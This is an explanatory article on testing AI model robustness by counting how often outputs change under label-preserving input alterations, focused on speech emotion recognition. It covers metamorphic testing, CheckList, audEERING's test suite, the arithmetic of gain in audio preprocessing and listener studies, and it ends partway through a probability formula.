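# Testing the robustness of AI models by counting how often their outputs change when inputs are altered

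## What the test does and where it comes from

One way to test an AI model for robustness is to alter its inputs in a way that should make no difference, run the model on both versions of each input, and count how often the output changes. The tester does not need access to the model's weights or training data, or the correct output for any input. The method is a *behavioural test*, which judges a model only by its outputs for chosen inputs. The idea came to machine learning from software engineering, where testers had long struggled to test programs whose correct output nobody knew.

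In an invented example of the test, a speech emotion classifier assigns each speech recording one of four labels: anger, happiness, neutral or sadness. A tester makes a slightly quieter copy of each of ten recordings, runs the classifier on all twenty files and writes down the labels.

| Recording | Output, original | Output, quieter copy | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neutral | neutral | no |
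| 2 | happiness | happiness | no |
| 3 | anger | neutral | yes |
| 4 | sadness | sadness | no |
| 5 | neutral | neutral | no |
| 6 | anger | anger | no |
| 7 | neutral | sadness | yes |
| 8 | happiness | happiness | no |
| 9 | anger | anger | no |
| 10 | sadness | sadness | no |

Two of the ten labels changed, so the *changed-output rate* is 20%. If f is the model, T the alteration and x₁ to x_N the inputs, then

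changed-output rate = (number of inputs for which f(T(xᵢ)) differs from f(xᵢ)) / N.

It is also called the flip rate or failure rate. Some authors report its complement, the *unchanged rate*, as a "percentage of unchanged predictions", which is 80% here.

Four decisions went into that figure, and they are the working parts of every test of this kind.

The tester picked a *transformation*, or *perturbation*, which is a defined alteration of the input. She chose to lower the *gain*, the factor that multiplies every value in the waveform. Engineers usually give gain in decibels, where a negative value reduces the amplitude, so she might have written −2 dB.

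She also assumed that the transformation was *label-preserving*, meaning that it did not change the right answer for any recording. That assumption needs a separate check, because if listeners heard less anger in the quieter copy of recording 3, the switch from anger to neutral would be correct.

The next addition was a comparison rule, which defines when two outputs count as different. This is trivial for labels, but many speech models output a number, such as a score between 0 and 1 for arousal (how activated the speaker sounds). These scores tend to change slightly whenever the audio changes, so the tester has to set a *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as no change.

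The last part is the rate and any conclusion the tester draws from it. Some test suites set a *pass threshold*, the unchanged rate a model must reach to pass. The classifier above fails at a threshold of 95%. With only ten recordings, a single changed label would have lowered the unchanged rate to 90% and also failed it, so a verdict from a sample this small deserves little weight.

A test with these parts, in which the model passes if its output stays the same after a label-preserving transformation, is an *invariance test*.

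### The oracle problem

Testers of ordinary software give a program an input and compare its output with the correct one. The difficult part is determining the correct output. Software engineers call a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour a *test oracle*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978 and survey what researchers have tried since.

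Many programs have no practical oracle, often because people write them to find answers they do not have. One remedy is to build the software twice, with separate teams, and compare the two versions. Barr and colleagues note that otherwise a person has to inspect the outputs by hand.

Testers can check a program more easily if its outputs must obey a known rule, because they don't need to know the correct outputs. Suppose a program computes sin x to 100 significant figures. Nobody can tell at a glance whether its output for x = 1.234 is right in the last few places, but sin(π − x) = sin x holds for every x. So the tester runs the program on both 1.234 and π − 1.234 (about 1.9076) and compares the outputs. Both should begin 0.9438 and agree to the last figure, apart from rounding. If they differ from the sixtieth figure onward, the program has a fault.

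The equation serves here as a *metamorphic relation*, a rule about how the outputs for related inputs must relate. A tester can check it without knowing the correct output for any of them. The name comes from *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998). Chen, Cheung and Yiu noted that testers usually do nothing further with a test case once the program appears to handle it correctly. They proposed building new test cases from these apparent successes, on the assumption that the program still contains errors that the original case did not expose.

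One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, checking that a path is the shortest is about as hard as finding it. But if each link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a. Chen and colleagues planted an error in the step that updates distances. For one query, the faulty program returned a path of length 34, which looks plausible by itself. Running the query backwards exposed the error, as did splitting the path at an intermediate point and checking that the two partial distances added up to the total.

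The reversal fails as a test in a network with one-way links, because the return trip can have a different length. Telling whether an alteration is a fair test for a given network therefore requires knowledge of the problem. The label check in an invariance test also serves to determine whether an alteration is fair.

Another of the 1998 examples is an invariance test, though it isn't called one. It tests a program that solves systems of linear equations. Swapping any two equations does not change the solution, so if the program's output changes, the program is at fault.

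Some metamorphic relations allow the output to change. For example, Barr and colleagues describe tests of web search engines, which can check that a narrower query returns no more pages than a broader one. They also point out that checking for equal outputs is usually not enough when a program's output varies between runs on the same input, as it does for some classifiers.

Metamorphic relations give only a partial oracle. A violation proves that the program has a fault, but the absence of violations is only weak evidence that the program is correct. For example, a sine program that returned zero for every input would always satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x.

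The rule about sines is a theorem, so a program that violates it must contain an error. The speech test relies instead on a claim about human listeners, that a quieter recording expresses the same emotion. This is very plausible for a small change in volume and less so for a large one. A changed emotion label therefore shows an error in the classifier only to the extent that the claim holds.

### Why the test needs no labelled data

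The classifier's label for recording 3 in the table changed from anger to neutral. If the quieter copy has the same right label as the original, and there is only one right label, then at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The tester does not know which one (perhaps both are, if the speaker was happy). Two pairs changed, so on the same assumption at least two of the twenty outputs are wrong. She can work this out without knowing the true emotions, which the table does not list.

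The argument also applies to numerical outputs. If two scores for the same true value differ by more than the tolerance, at least one of them is wrong by more than half the tolerance.

An unchanged output does not show that the classifier is correct. In each of the eight unchanged pairs, it may be right both times or wrong both times. A classifier that output "neutral" for every recording would be useless, but its changed-output rate would be zero.

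An invariance test still saves a lot of work. To label recordings by emotion, people have to listen to each one and rate it, and raters disagree. The test replaces these ratings with a single judgement about the transformation, which covers every recording the transformation applies to. The tester can therefore use any audio she has, including audio from the setting where the model will run. Chen and colleagues made a similar case for ordinary software in 1998. They argued that a program in daily use handles so much data that normally nobody verifies its outputs, but that testers can still use a metamorphic relation to catch errors.

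### CheckList

Researchers had been altering inputs to probe machine learning models for some years when Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put such tests into a common framework for language models, called CheckList. They argued that accuracy on held-out data often overstates how well a model will do in practice, and that a single summary figure gives little help in finding where it fails. CheckList is a grid. The rows are capabilities a language model should have, such as handling negation, names or typing errors. The columns are three types of test.

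A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple examples with known answers, like the unit tests that programmers write for small pieces of code. To test how a sentiment model, which rates text as positive, negative or neutral, handles negation, the tester fills in a template to produce sentences such as "I didn't love the food," which the model should rate as negative. The examples must be labeled, but this takes little work because whoever writes the template knows what its sentences mean.

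The test already described is the invariance test, which Ribeiro and colleagues took from metamorphic testing. Their example for names is to change "Cuba" to "Canada" in a customer's tweet asking an airline for flights. The sentiment should stay the same.

In a *directional expectation test*, the alteration should move the output in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to the end of a tweet to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. This test also works on unlabelled text, because it only compares two outputs.

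Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. When the place name was changed, Microsoft's service failed in 7.0% of cases, Google's in 20.8% and Amazon's in 14.8%. Adding a random web link or user name to a tweet, which should be harmless, made Amazon's service fail in 24.8% of cases. Google's service failed 34.6% of the time on the directional test with added insults. The researchers got similar results in April 2020, but these figures can't be used to judge what the three companies sell now.

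For the invariance tests, Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. A borderline case whose probability slipped from just above the cut-off to just below it did not count. Their failure rates can therefore be lower than the share of outputs that changed, and a reader comparing them with another study's rates needs to know which rule each study used.

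One of their invariance tests resembles the reversed path query of 1998. The task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, which doesn't depend on the order of the questions. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that the researchers had trained for the task, were right about 91% of the time on the standard benchmark. Swapping the two questions still changed BERT's output in 4.4% of cases and RoBERTa's in 2.2%. These rates are small, but they show the models breaking a rule that follows from the definition of the task, which the benchmark score doesn't measure.

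Microsoft's sentiment team spent about five hours with CheckList and came up with roughly 30 tests, around half of them invariance or directional tests. The team found many bugs it had not known about in a product it already tested heavily. In a more controlled study, 18 participants each had two hours to test a model. Those with CheckList's list of capabilities and its templates found 6.2 significant bugs on average, against 2.2 for those without. But participants in that study wrote only minimum functionality tests, so it is not evidence for the invariance test in particular.

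### A test suite for speech

Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2023) proposed the first general testing approach of this sort for speech emotion recognition in *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*. Most of them work at audEERING, a German company, and the journal version appeared in 2025. They designed the tests to reveal differences in behaviour between models that look equally accurate, for instance when one relies on the sentiment of the words rather than the tone of voice. The tests are black-box, meaning they use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they apply to models of any architecture.

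The suite has three groups of tests. Correctness tests measure how closely the outputs match the true labels. For numerical outputs, one of the main measures is the *concordance correlation coefficient* (CCC), which is 1 when predictions equal the true values. Fairness tests compare a model's behaviour across groups of speakers, such as men and women or people with different accents. Robustness tests alter the audio. The changed-output rate belongs to this group, though the suite reports its complement, the unchanged rate. Some alterations shift the gain slightly, by between −2 and +2 dB according to audEERING's *Method Tests*, the suite's online documentation. Others add noise at a set *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), the level of the wanted sound relative to the noise, in decibels.

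When the data has emotion labels, most of the robustness tests also measure how far accuracy drops. The tests that compare recording conditions use no labels. In one, Derington and colleagues took speech from TIMIT, a corpus of 630 people reading sentences in American English, simulated how it would sound in different rooms, and counted how many outputs stayed the same.

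## How lowering the volume reaches a model's output

A change of volume is about the simplest alteration a tester can make to a recording. The values in a waveform are called *samples*, and a gain given in decibels multiplies each of them by a factor g:

g = 10^(dB/20)

A setting of −2 dB multiplies the amplitude by about 0.794, and −20 dB multiplies it by 0.1. When reductions are combined, their decibels add and their factors multiply, so two reductions of 6 dB equal one of 12 dB, with a factor of about 0.25. Many audio models work with power instead of amplitude. Power is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so its factor is 10^(dB/10).

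| Gain | Amplitude factor | Power factor |
|---|---|---|
| −1 dB | 0.891 | 0.794 |
| −2 dB | 0.794 | 0.631 |
| −6 dB | 0.501 | 0.251 |
| −20 dB | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| +2 dB | 1.259 | 1.585 |
| +6 dB | 1.995 | 3.981 |

Listeners tend to judge a sound as roughly half as loud after a 10 dB drop. By that rule, lowering a recording by 2 dB is a slight change, while lowering it by 20 dB leaves it about a quarter as loud.

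The audio passes through several processing steps, and the effect of the gain depends on what each step does. Resampling, for example, is linear, so multiplying every input sample by 0.794 multiplies every output sample by the same factor. Other steps cancel the factor or convert it into something else. Problems usually start at a step that compares the audio with a fixed level.

### Saving the quieter copy

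Testers often save the quieter copy as a 16-bit file, which stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Halving the amplitude, a reduction of about 6 dB, halves the number of steps the waveform spans and so removes about one bit of precision. A 20 dB reduction divides each sample by ten and loses a little over three bits. A sample with the value 3 becomes 0.3, which the software rounds to 0, so the faintest parts of the recording become digital silence.

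Rounding matters less for ordinary speech than it might seem. It acts like faint noise whose *root mean square* (RMS), the usual measure of a waveform's average size, is about 0.29 of one step. A speech recording with an RMS of 0.05, on a scale where 1 is the largest value the file can hold, is about 75 dB above this noise. Lowering the recording's volume by 20 dB still leaves it about 55 dB above the noise.

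Derington and colleagues designed the alterations in the speech emotion suite's small-changes tests to seem subtle to a listener. The mildest white noise among them is 45 dB below the speech. The example recording would have to be lowered by about 30 dB before rounding noise reached that level relative to the speech. If it were lowered by 60 dB, the rounding noise would be only 15 dB below the speech, and the copy would be plainly noisy.

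Turning the volume back up amplifies the rounding noise along with the speech, so it does not undo the damage. To test whether rounding changes the output, a tester can lower a recording by 20 dB, save it, raise it by 20 dB and run the model on the result. The level is now back where it started, so any difference from the original output comes from rounding. She can avoid this noise by keeping the samples as floating-point numbers, whose relative precision hardly depends on their size.

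### Steps with a fixed threshold

Many speech systems begin with a *speech detector*, which discards silence so that the model processes only speech. A simple detector measures the RMS of each short stretch of audio and keeps the stretch if the value is above a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05. A stretch with an RMS of 0.06 passes. At −2 dB its RMS falls to 0.048 and the detector discards it, along with every other stretch that originally measured between 0.05 and 0.063. At −20 dB the detector keeps only stretches that originally measured above 0.5, which is far louder than speech in an ordinary recording, so the model would probably receive nothing.

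Rescaling the audio afterwards cannot restore words the detector has discarded. If the detector drops the quiet stretches of an interview and keeps the loud ones, an emotion model might even return a higher arousal score after the tester lowers the volume.

Some detectors instead set their threshold relative to the recording's own level, so the threshold falls with the speech and they make the same decisions at any volume. A tester who finds many changed outputs should therefore compare what the detector passed on in the two runs before attributing the changes to the model.

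### Models that rescale the waveform

Some models take a waveform that software has first shifted to an average of zero and scaled to a variance of one. If μ is the average of the samples and σ their standard deviation, each sample x becomes

z = (x − μ) / σ.

Multiply the recording by g, and x, μ and σ all grow or shrink by the same factor. It appears on both sides of the fraction and cancels:

(gx − gμ) / (gσ) = (x − μ) / σ.

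The model receives the same numbers as before, apart from rounding errors. Peak normalisation, which divides the recording by its largest absolute value, also cancels the gain.

wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that Facebook released in 2020, is designed for input with zero mean and unit variance. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people use to run it, performs the scaling with one small departure from the formula. It adds 10⁻⁷ to the variance before taking the square root, so that a silent file does not cause a division by zero.

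The added constant makes the cancellation slightly inexact. The recording with an RMS of 0.05 has a variance of about 0.0025, and the constant is negligible beside it. After a 20 dB reduction, the variance is 0.000025 and the rescaled waveform is 0.2% too small. The cancellation fails only at around −60 dB, where the rescaled waveform is about 16% of its intended size.

If the scaling is switched on and no earlier step uses a fixed threshold, the unchanged rate in a gain test on wav2vec 2.0 should therefore be at or very close to 100%, at both −2 dB and −20 dB. A few labels might still flip where the model's top two candidates are almost exactly tied. Users can switch the scaling off, so a tester who finds many changes at −6 dB should check that setting first.

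A score of 100% would also be weak evidence about what the model has learned, because a network with random weights would get the same score if the same scaling came first. The test would be useful for confirming that the preprocessing works, but it would not show how other changes in recording conditions affect the network's output.

The cancellation works only if the gain is the same throughout the recording. If the volume drops halfway through, perhaps because the speaker turns away, a single scaling factor for the whole file cannot restore the second half without making the first half too loud.

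### Models that take a spectrogram

Other models start from a *spectrogram*, a grid that gives the power of the sound in each frequency band at each moment. They usually take its logarithm, because the power in speech varies enormously. If a cell of the grid holds the power P, a gain of g changes its logarithm to

log₁₀(g²P) = log₁₀ P + dB/10.

So the gain adds the same amount to every cell. The contrast between loud and quiet cells doesn't change, and a preprocessing step that subtracts the recording's average from each frequency band would remove the shift. Without that step, every value the network receives is a little lower.

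The equation fails for very quiet cells. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so software either adds a small constant to each power before taking the logarithm or raises very small values to a fixed floor. The added constant stays the same when the volume is lowered, so the logarithm shifts by the full amount in cells where the power is much larger than the constant and almost not at all where it is much smaller. For a reduction of 20 dB, the logarithm changes as follows.

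| Original power, as a multiple of the constant | Change in the log value |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | −20.0 dB |
| 100 | −17.0 dB |
| 10 | −10.0 dB |
| 1 | −3.0 dB |
| 0.1 | −0.4 dB |

The loudest cells drop by 20 dB and the quietest barely change, so the contrast between the top and bottom rows of the table falls from about 40 dB to about 20 dB. Faint consonants and the ends of words get closer to the background level. Because the gain has now changed the spectrogram's shape as well as its overall level, subtracting an average no longer undoes the change.

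Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, scales its spectrograms in a less usual way. Its code first raises any power below 10⁻¹⁰ to that value and takes the logarithm to base 10. It then finds the largest value in the spectrogram and raises any value more than 8 units (80 dB) below this maximum to exactly 8 units below it. Finally, it adds 4 to each value and divides the result by 4.

The second of these floors moves down as the recording gets quieter, so it leaves a uniform shift intact. The fixed floor takes over only if the largest power in the spectrogram is below 0.01, which requires a very faint recording. Nothing in the procedure removes the shift, so a gain of −2 dB lowers every value by 0.05 and a gain of −20 dB by 0.5, on a scale where the loudest cell and the floor are at most 2 apart.

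Whisper's preprocessing does not guarantee an unchanged transcript when the volume is lowered. OpenAI trained the model on hundreds of thousands of hours of audio from the web, which must have varied widely in volume, so small shifts probably have little effect on its output. Lowering the volume by 2 dB should change few transcripts, and lowering it by 20 dB possibly more. The number has to be measured, whereas for wav2vec 2.0 the arithmetic is nearly enough to predict the result.

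A spectrogram model can also learn to use volume. In a corpus where actors all stand at the same distance from a studio microphone, angry speech will tend to be louder than sad speech, and a network trained on it could learn to predict the label from volume. This would fail on phone recordings made at an unknown volume setting. An invariance test with gain is well suited to finding this problem because it changes only the volume of the voice.

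### Turning the volume up

Raising the gain is the same multiplication with a factor above 1, but unlike lowering the gain, it can cause *clipping*. A 16-bit file limits how large a sample can be, and clipping cuts off any sample at that limit. At +6 dB, samples of 0.3, 0.6 and −0.7 should become about 0.6, 1.2 and −1.4, but in the saved file they become about 0.6, 1 and −1.

Clipping flattens the peaks of the waveform and adds frequencies that were not in the original sound. Rescaling to unit variance doesn't reverse this because the original heights of the peaks are lost, so even wav2vec 2.0 would receive a different input. A gain of +2 dB clips any recording whose peaks exceed 0.794 of the maximum. Many published recordings have peaks close to the maximum because an engineer has already made them as loud as the format allows.

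If a model's output changes on a loud, clipped copy, the cause could be the volume or the distortion. A tester can isolate the effect of volume by using only negative gains or by keeping amplified samples in floating point, which preserves values above 1. audEERING tests clipping separately by deliberately clipping between 0.1% and 0.3% of the input.

Tests of other alterations can also change the volume. A filter that removes low frequencies makes the recording quieter, so a changed output might be due to the lower volume rather than the missing frequencies. In its simulation of a poor telephone line, audEERING keeps the overall volume the same when it applies the filters, as far as it can without clipping.

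### What the suite's gain test measures

The gain test in the speech emotion suite changes each recording by −2, −1, +1 or +2 dB, chosen at random, and requires more than 95% of the outputs to stay the same. On average, half of the recordings become louder, so the rate combines the effects of raising and lowering the volume.

Averaging across the four settings can hide a weakness at one of them. A model might change its output for 10% of recordings at −2 dB and for none at the other three settings. Because only about a quarter of the recordings get −2 dB, the unchanged rate would be about 97.5% and the model would pass. A tester who cares about quiet recordings would learn more by running every recording at each setting and plotting the unchanged rate against the gain.

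Derington and colleagues ran the test on eleven models, but their paper gives no separate result for gain. It reports the share of robustness tests each model passed, and gain has very little effect on that share. For arousal, the paper has 64 robustness tests in six groups. The group for small changes applies ten alterations to two datasets, and two of the resulting 20 tests concern gain. The overall score averages the six groups, so a model that failed both gain tests would lose one sixtieth of the total, or about 1.7 percentage points. The same fraction holds for dominance, valence and the emotion categories.

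The most robust model passed 69% of the tests on average, and the least robust passed 26%. At most 1.7 percentage points of that gap can come from gain, and the overall scores don't show whether any of it does.

Comparing the models' individual gain results would be a good check on the predictions above. Several of the eleven models are versions of wav2vec 2.0, which takes the raw waveform, and one, a convolutional network called CNN14, takes a log spectrogram. If the waveforms were scaled to unit variance, the wav2vec 2.0 models should pass the gain test almost perfectly. CNN14 lacks this scaling, so a change in volume could still alter its output. The paper does not describe how the inputs were scaled, so it is unclear whether the prediction for the wav2vec 2.0 models applies.

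The suite also doesn't test reductions larger than 2 dB, which leaves a waveform with nearly 80% of its amplitude. Testers can't infer from a pass at that level what would happen with a 20 dB reduction, where fixed thresholds and the constant inside the logarithm have much more effect. The arithmetic in this section suggests where to expect problems with such large reductions, but not how often outputs would change.

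### Three meanings of "quieter"

A gain test only turns down the volume of a finished recording, so it doesn't cover recordings that are quiet because the microphone was far away or the speaker talked softly.

Turning a recording down does not change its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If the speech has an RMS of 0.05 and the background hum 0.005, the ratio is 20 dB. A 6 dB reduction lowers both values by about half, to 0.025 and 0.0025, so the ratio is still 20 dB.

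Moving the microphone away from the person speaking lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Each doubling of the distance lowers the sound that travels directly from the mouth by about 6 dB, while the room's noise and echoes stay at roughly the same level. Going from 1 metre to 4 metres therefore lowers the SNR by about 12 dB, and the ratio of direct sound to echoes by a similar amount. The recording may not be quiet, because many devices automatically raise the gain when speech is faint. Rescaling the waveform cannot restore either ratio.

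The suite tests this situation in two ways, and the outputs change far more often than the 95% requirement for small changes would allow. audEERING's *Robustness recording condition* compares a headset microphone with two other devices recording the same speech at the same time. Four models left between 28% and 79% of their arousal scores unchanged, but the devices differ in more than distance, so position can't explain all of the changes. *Robustness simulated recording condition* isolates position better by comparing simulated positions with one at 1 metre. Four other models left an average of between 75% and 87% of their scores unchanged. The simulation adds a room's echo to clean speech but not its noise, so it probably understates the effect of a distant microphone.

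Speaking softly changes the sound of a voice as well as its volume. The high frequencies weaken more than the low ones, pitch often falls, and in a whisper the vocal folds stop vibrating. If a recording of a shout is turned down, most listeners would still recognise it as a shout.

The suite tests parts of this difference separately. Its gain test changes the level without changing the balance of frequencies. In its *spectral tilt* test, Derington and colleagues boost either the low or the high frequencies while holding the overall level steady where they can. Soft speech changes both the level and the balance of frequencies, along with the pitch, which Derington and colleagues note is related to arousal.

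The right answer may change as well. A person who says the same sentence more softly may be calmer or sadder, so an emotion model that returned the same scores for both versions could be making a mistake. This problem doesn't arise for speech recognition, because the words are the same however softly someone says them. A tester could therefore fairly use paired recordings of normal and soft speech in an invariance test of transcription, but to test an emotion model she would first need listeners to judge the emotion in each pair.

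## Other transformations, and checking that the right answer survives them

Gain is one of about twenty alterations in the speech emotion suite. The table lists the others, with settings from audEERING's documentation. Where a row gives several values, the software picks one at random. audEERING links only some alterations to a real event, so most entries in the last column are only plausible matches.

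| Transformation | Setting | Real event it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Added tone | steady tone between 5,000 and 7,000 Hz, 40, 45 or 50 dB below the speech (comparing peaks) | whine from a charger or screen |
| Added silence | 100, 500 or 1,000 samples at the start or end | a recording that starts early or stops late |
| Cropping | 100, 500 or 1,000 samples removed from the start or end | pressing the record button late |
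| Clipping | 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.3% of the input | speaking too close to the microphone |
| High-pass filter | cutoff at 50, 100 or 150 Hz | a small microphone that picks up little bass |
| Low-pass filter | cutoff at 6,500, 7,000 or 7,500 Hz | a microphone that dulls the treble |
| Faint white noise | 35, 40 or 45 dB SNR | hiss from the recorder's electronics |
| Louder white noise | 20 dB SNR | hiss from a poor recorder |
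| Babble | 4 to 7 other voices, 20 dB SNR | a café |
| Environmental noise | 20 dB SNR | rain, footsteps, an idling car |
| Music | 20 dB SNR | a radio in the room |
| Cough or sneeze | one, at a random point, 10 dB SNR | someone else in the room |
| Low-quality phone | compression, phone codec, added noise | a poor telephone line |
| Spectral tilt | boosts the low or the high frequencies | a different microphone |
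| Simulated position | various positions, compared with 1 metre | moving around the room |
| Simulated room | various rooms, compared with a recording booth | calling from a kitchen or a stairwell |

Most of the alterations in the first seven rows are hard to hear. At 16,000 samples per second, the rate audEERING uses after its phone simulation, cropping 1,000 samples removes a sixteenth of a second. The two filters are of the gentlest kind, which weakens the frequencies beyond the cutoff gradually. A high-pass filter of this kind with its cutoff at f_c multiplies the amplitude at frequency f by

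1 / √(1 + (f_c/f)²).

A man's voice might have its lowest frequency at 100 Hz. That component loses about 1 dB with the cutoff at 50 Hz and about 5 dB with the cutoff at 150 Hz.

To add noise at a chosen SNR, the software scales the noise before mixing it in. For an SNR of s decibels the scaling factor is

k = (RMS of speech / RMS of noise) × 10^(−s/20).

If the speech has an RMS of 0.05 and a street recording has an RMS of 0.02, an SNR of 20 dB requires noise with an RMS of 0.005, so the recording is multiplied by k = 0.25. At 40 dB, k is 0.025. At 0 dB, k is 2.5 and the noise is as strong as the speech.

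The setting for the added tone looks similar but uses peaks instead of RMS values. This makes a large difference because speech has higher peaks relative to its RMS than a steady tone does. If the speech above peaks at 0.5, a tone 40 dB below that peaks at 0.005 and has an RMS of about 0.0035. The SNR measured by RMS is then only 23 dB.

The phone simulation evens out loud and quiet passages, then encodes the speech with a mobile phone codec at 8,000 samples per second, which removes everything above 4,000 Hz. It then restores the original sample rate, scales the peaks, and adds faint high-frequency noise. If the output changes, the tester has to run the steps separately to find out which one was responsible.

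Other researchers use much harsher settings. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) describes a test that mixes city noise into podcast speech at 0 dB. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), a benchmark for speech recognition, includes amplification by factors of 10 to 40, or about 20 to 32 dB, whereas audEERING stops at 2 dB. "Robust to noise" can therefore refer to very different amounts of noise. The harsher the setting, the less safely a tester can assume that the right answer is still the same.

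### Counterparts for images and text

Testers alter images and text in similar ways. Brightening a photograph multiplies its pixel values, just as gain multiplies the samples of a recording, and values above the maximum are clipped. Blurring an image applies a low-pass filter to it.

| Input | Alteration | What it resembles | A case where the right answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | brightness | a different exposure | the model has to tell dawn from midday |
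| Image | shift by a few pixels | a slight movement of the camera | an object at the edge leaves the picture |
| Image | blur | poor focus | the model has to read small print |
| Text | typing error | hasty typing | "not good" becomes "now good" |
| Text | paraphrase | another writer's wording | "excellent" becomes "fine" |
| Text | changed name | a different customer | the question is about the person named |

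Researchers now use the same relations to test large language models. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that uses them to look for social bias and invented answers. A test for bias might change the name in a job application and check that the model's assessment stays the same.

Each entry in the last column is a case where a tester would count a correct change in the output as a failure. Some are easy to screen out. For example, a program can check whether a typing error has produced another real word. Paraphrases are harder, because someone has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing.

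### Simulated rooms and paired recordings

To simulate a room, audEERING uses an *impulse response*, a recording of how the room answers a very short click. It contains the click itself followed by all its echoes. If h is the impulse response and x the clean speech, the simulated recording is

y[n] = h[0]·x[n] + h[1]·x[n−1] + h[2]·x[n−2] + …

so each sample of speech sets off its own copy of the echoes. In the simplest case, h is 1 at the start, 0.5 at sample 800 and zero elsewhere. The listener then hears the speech followed by one echo at half the amplitude, a twentieth of a second later.

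These tests pass both versions of the input through a simulation. The room test compares speech in a simulated recording booth with the same speech in other simulated rooms at similar distances, so a changed output reflects a difference between rooms rather than an effect of the simulation itself.

The alternative is to use speech that several microphones recorded at once, as in the suite's recording-condition test. The speaker says the sentence only once, so her emotion and words are identical in every copy. The copies also contain things a simulation tends to leave out, such as real room noise, the way each device colours the sound and any automatic gain control.

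However, somebody has to set up the microphones and recruit speakers, so paired databases are scarce and cover only the devices their makers chose. The tester cannot raise the strength of the alteration step by step. She also has to line the recordings up in time, or the two versions will start at slightly different points in the sentence.

A third method is to play existing recordings over loudspeakers and record them again. *On the Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) used iCub, a humanoid robot, to re-record IEMOCAP, a corpus of acted emotional conversations. The new clips include the effects of a real room and a real robot's microphones, and they keep the original emotion labels. However, a loudspeaker doesn't radiate sound quite as a mouth does, and it also replays any noise or echo in the original recording.

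All three methods leave the speaker's own emotion unchanged, but they may change the emotion a listener hears. A distant, echoing copy of an angry sentence, for example, may sound less angry than the original. Emotion corpora usually take their labels from listeners, so most of these models learn to predict the emotion listeners hear.

### Fairness depends on the task

*DeepCruiser* (2018), a framework for testing neural networks that process sequences such as speech, has an early list of audio transformations, including filters, white noise, trimming, and changes of volume, speed and pitch. It warns that any of them, if strong enough, could make the audio unrecognisable even to people.

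Moderate changes of speed and pitch are fair in tests of speech recognition, because people say the same words at different speeds and pitches. They are suspect in tests of emotion recognition, since excited people tend to speak faster and higher. Cutting a small word such as "the" out of a recording hardly affects the emotion but changes the correct transcript. Cropping a sixteenth of a second can also matter for speech recognition if the recording begins right on a consonant.

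A tester therefore has to check that the correct label stays the same for each combination of alteration, strength and task. The easiest check is to listen. audEERING tuned all the small changes by applying them to one example file and adjusting the settings until the result sounded subtle. An alteration that people barely notice is unlikely to change the emotion they hear, so this standard is stricter than the test needs.

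The weakness is that there is only one example. By the filter formula, a high-pass cutoff at 150 Hz takes about 5 dB off the lowest component of a voice at 100 Hz, but less than 2 dB off one at 220 Hz, a typical pitch for a woman. If the example was a woman's voice, the filter would have sounded milder than it does on many men's voices. Cropping has the same problem, since it is inaudible in a file that begins with silence. A dozen varied recordings would have been a much better basis and taken little extra work. The background noises, the phone line and the simulated rooms are plainly audible, so the case that they preserve the label needs an argument other than subtlety.

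### Asking listeners

Someone testing a sentiment model can replace a word in a text with a synonym and be fairly sure that the meaning stays the same. In *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation to Improve the Performance of Emotion Recognition*, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2021) pointed out that speech has no such interchangeable parts, and instead measured which alterations change the emotion people hear.

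They took 900 clips from IEMOCAP, 100 for each combination of low, medium and high *activation* (another word for arousal) and low, medium and high *valence* (how pleasant the emotion is). They altered each clip in ten ways, using four background sounds and six edits drawn at random from a longer list, for 9,000 altered clips in total. Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, all native English speakers in the United States, heard each altered clip together with its original and judged whether the two had the same activation and valence. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority answer was used.

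Jaiswal's dissertation, *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023), gives more detail on the same study, which had 147 workers. The experiment ended for anyone who reported a difference between two identical clips, or who reported no difference when noise had made one clip incomprehensible. About 8% failed checks of this kind.

The next table gives the share of clips that most listeners heard as different. The study has separate shares for activation and valence, and the table shows the larger one.

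| Alteration | Heard as different |
|---|---|
| Lower pitch | 29% |
| Whole clip slowed to 0.75 times its speed | 28% |
| Sobbing added | 22% |
| Higher pitch | 22% |
| Laughter added | 17% |
| Whole clip sped up to 1.25 times its speed | 13% |
| "Uh" or "um" inserted, with long pauses | 10% |
| "Uh" or "um" inserted, no pauses | 6% |
| Background sounds (rain, coughs, creaking doors) | 5% at most |
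| Volume fading in or out | 4% |
| Room echo | 4% |
| One segment sped up | 1% |
| Small words or single letters dropped | 1% |

The 2021 paper reports the larger shares for pitch and speed under activation, but a table in the dissertation reverses the two columns. The paper's version is more plausible because both it and earlier research link faster, higher-pitched speech to higher activation. The size of the pitch change is also uncertain because the description of the method doesn't match the labels on the results.

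Still, the table clearly shows that listeners can ignore a noise from elsewhere in the room, even a loud one, and judge the voice. Their judgments change when an edit alters the voice itself or adds another emotional sound. The suite's selection looks sensible in this respect, because it includes coughs, noise and simulated rooms but no tests that shift the pitch or stretch the speech.

Some of the low figures are probably too low. A worker who answered "same" could go straight to the next pair, whereas "different" led to further questions. Jaiswal and Mower Provost saw this problem and paid bonuses for time spent, which may not have removed it entirely. The majority rule also hides changes that only some people hear. If each listener independently hears a change with probability p, the chance that at least two of three do so is

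3p²(1 − p) + p³.

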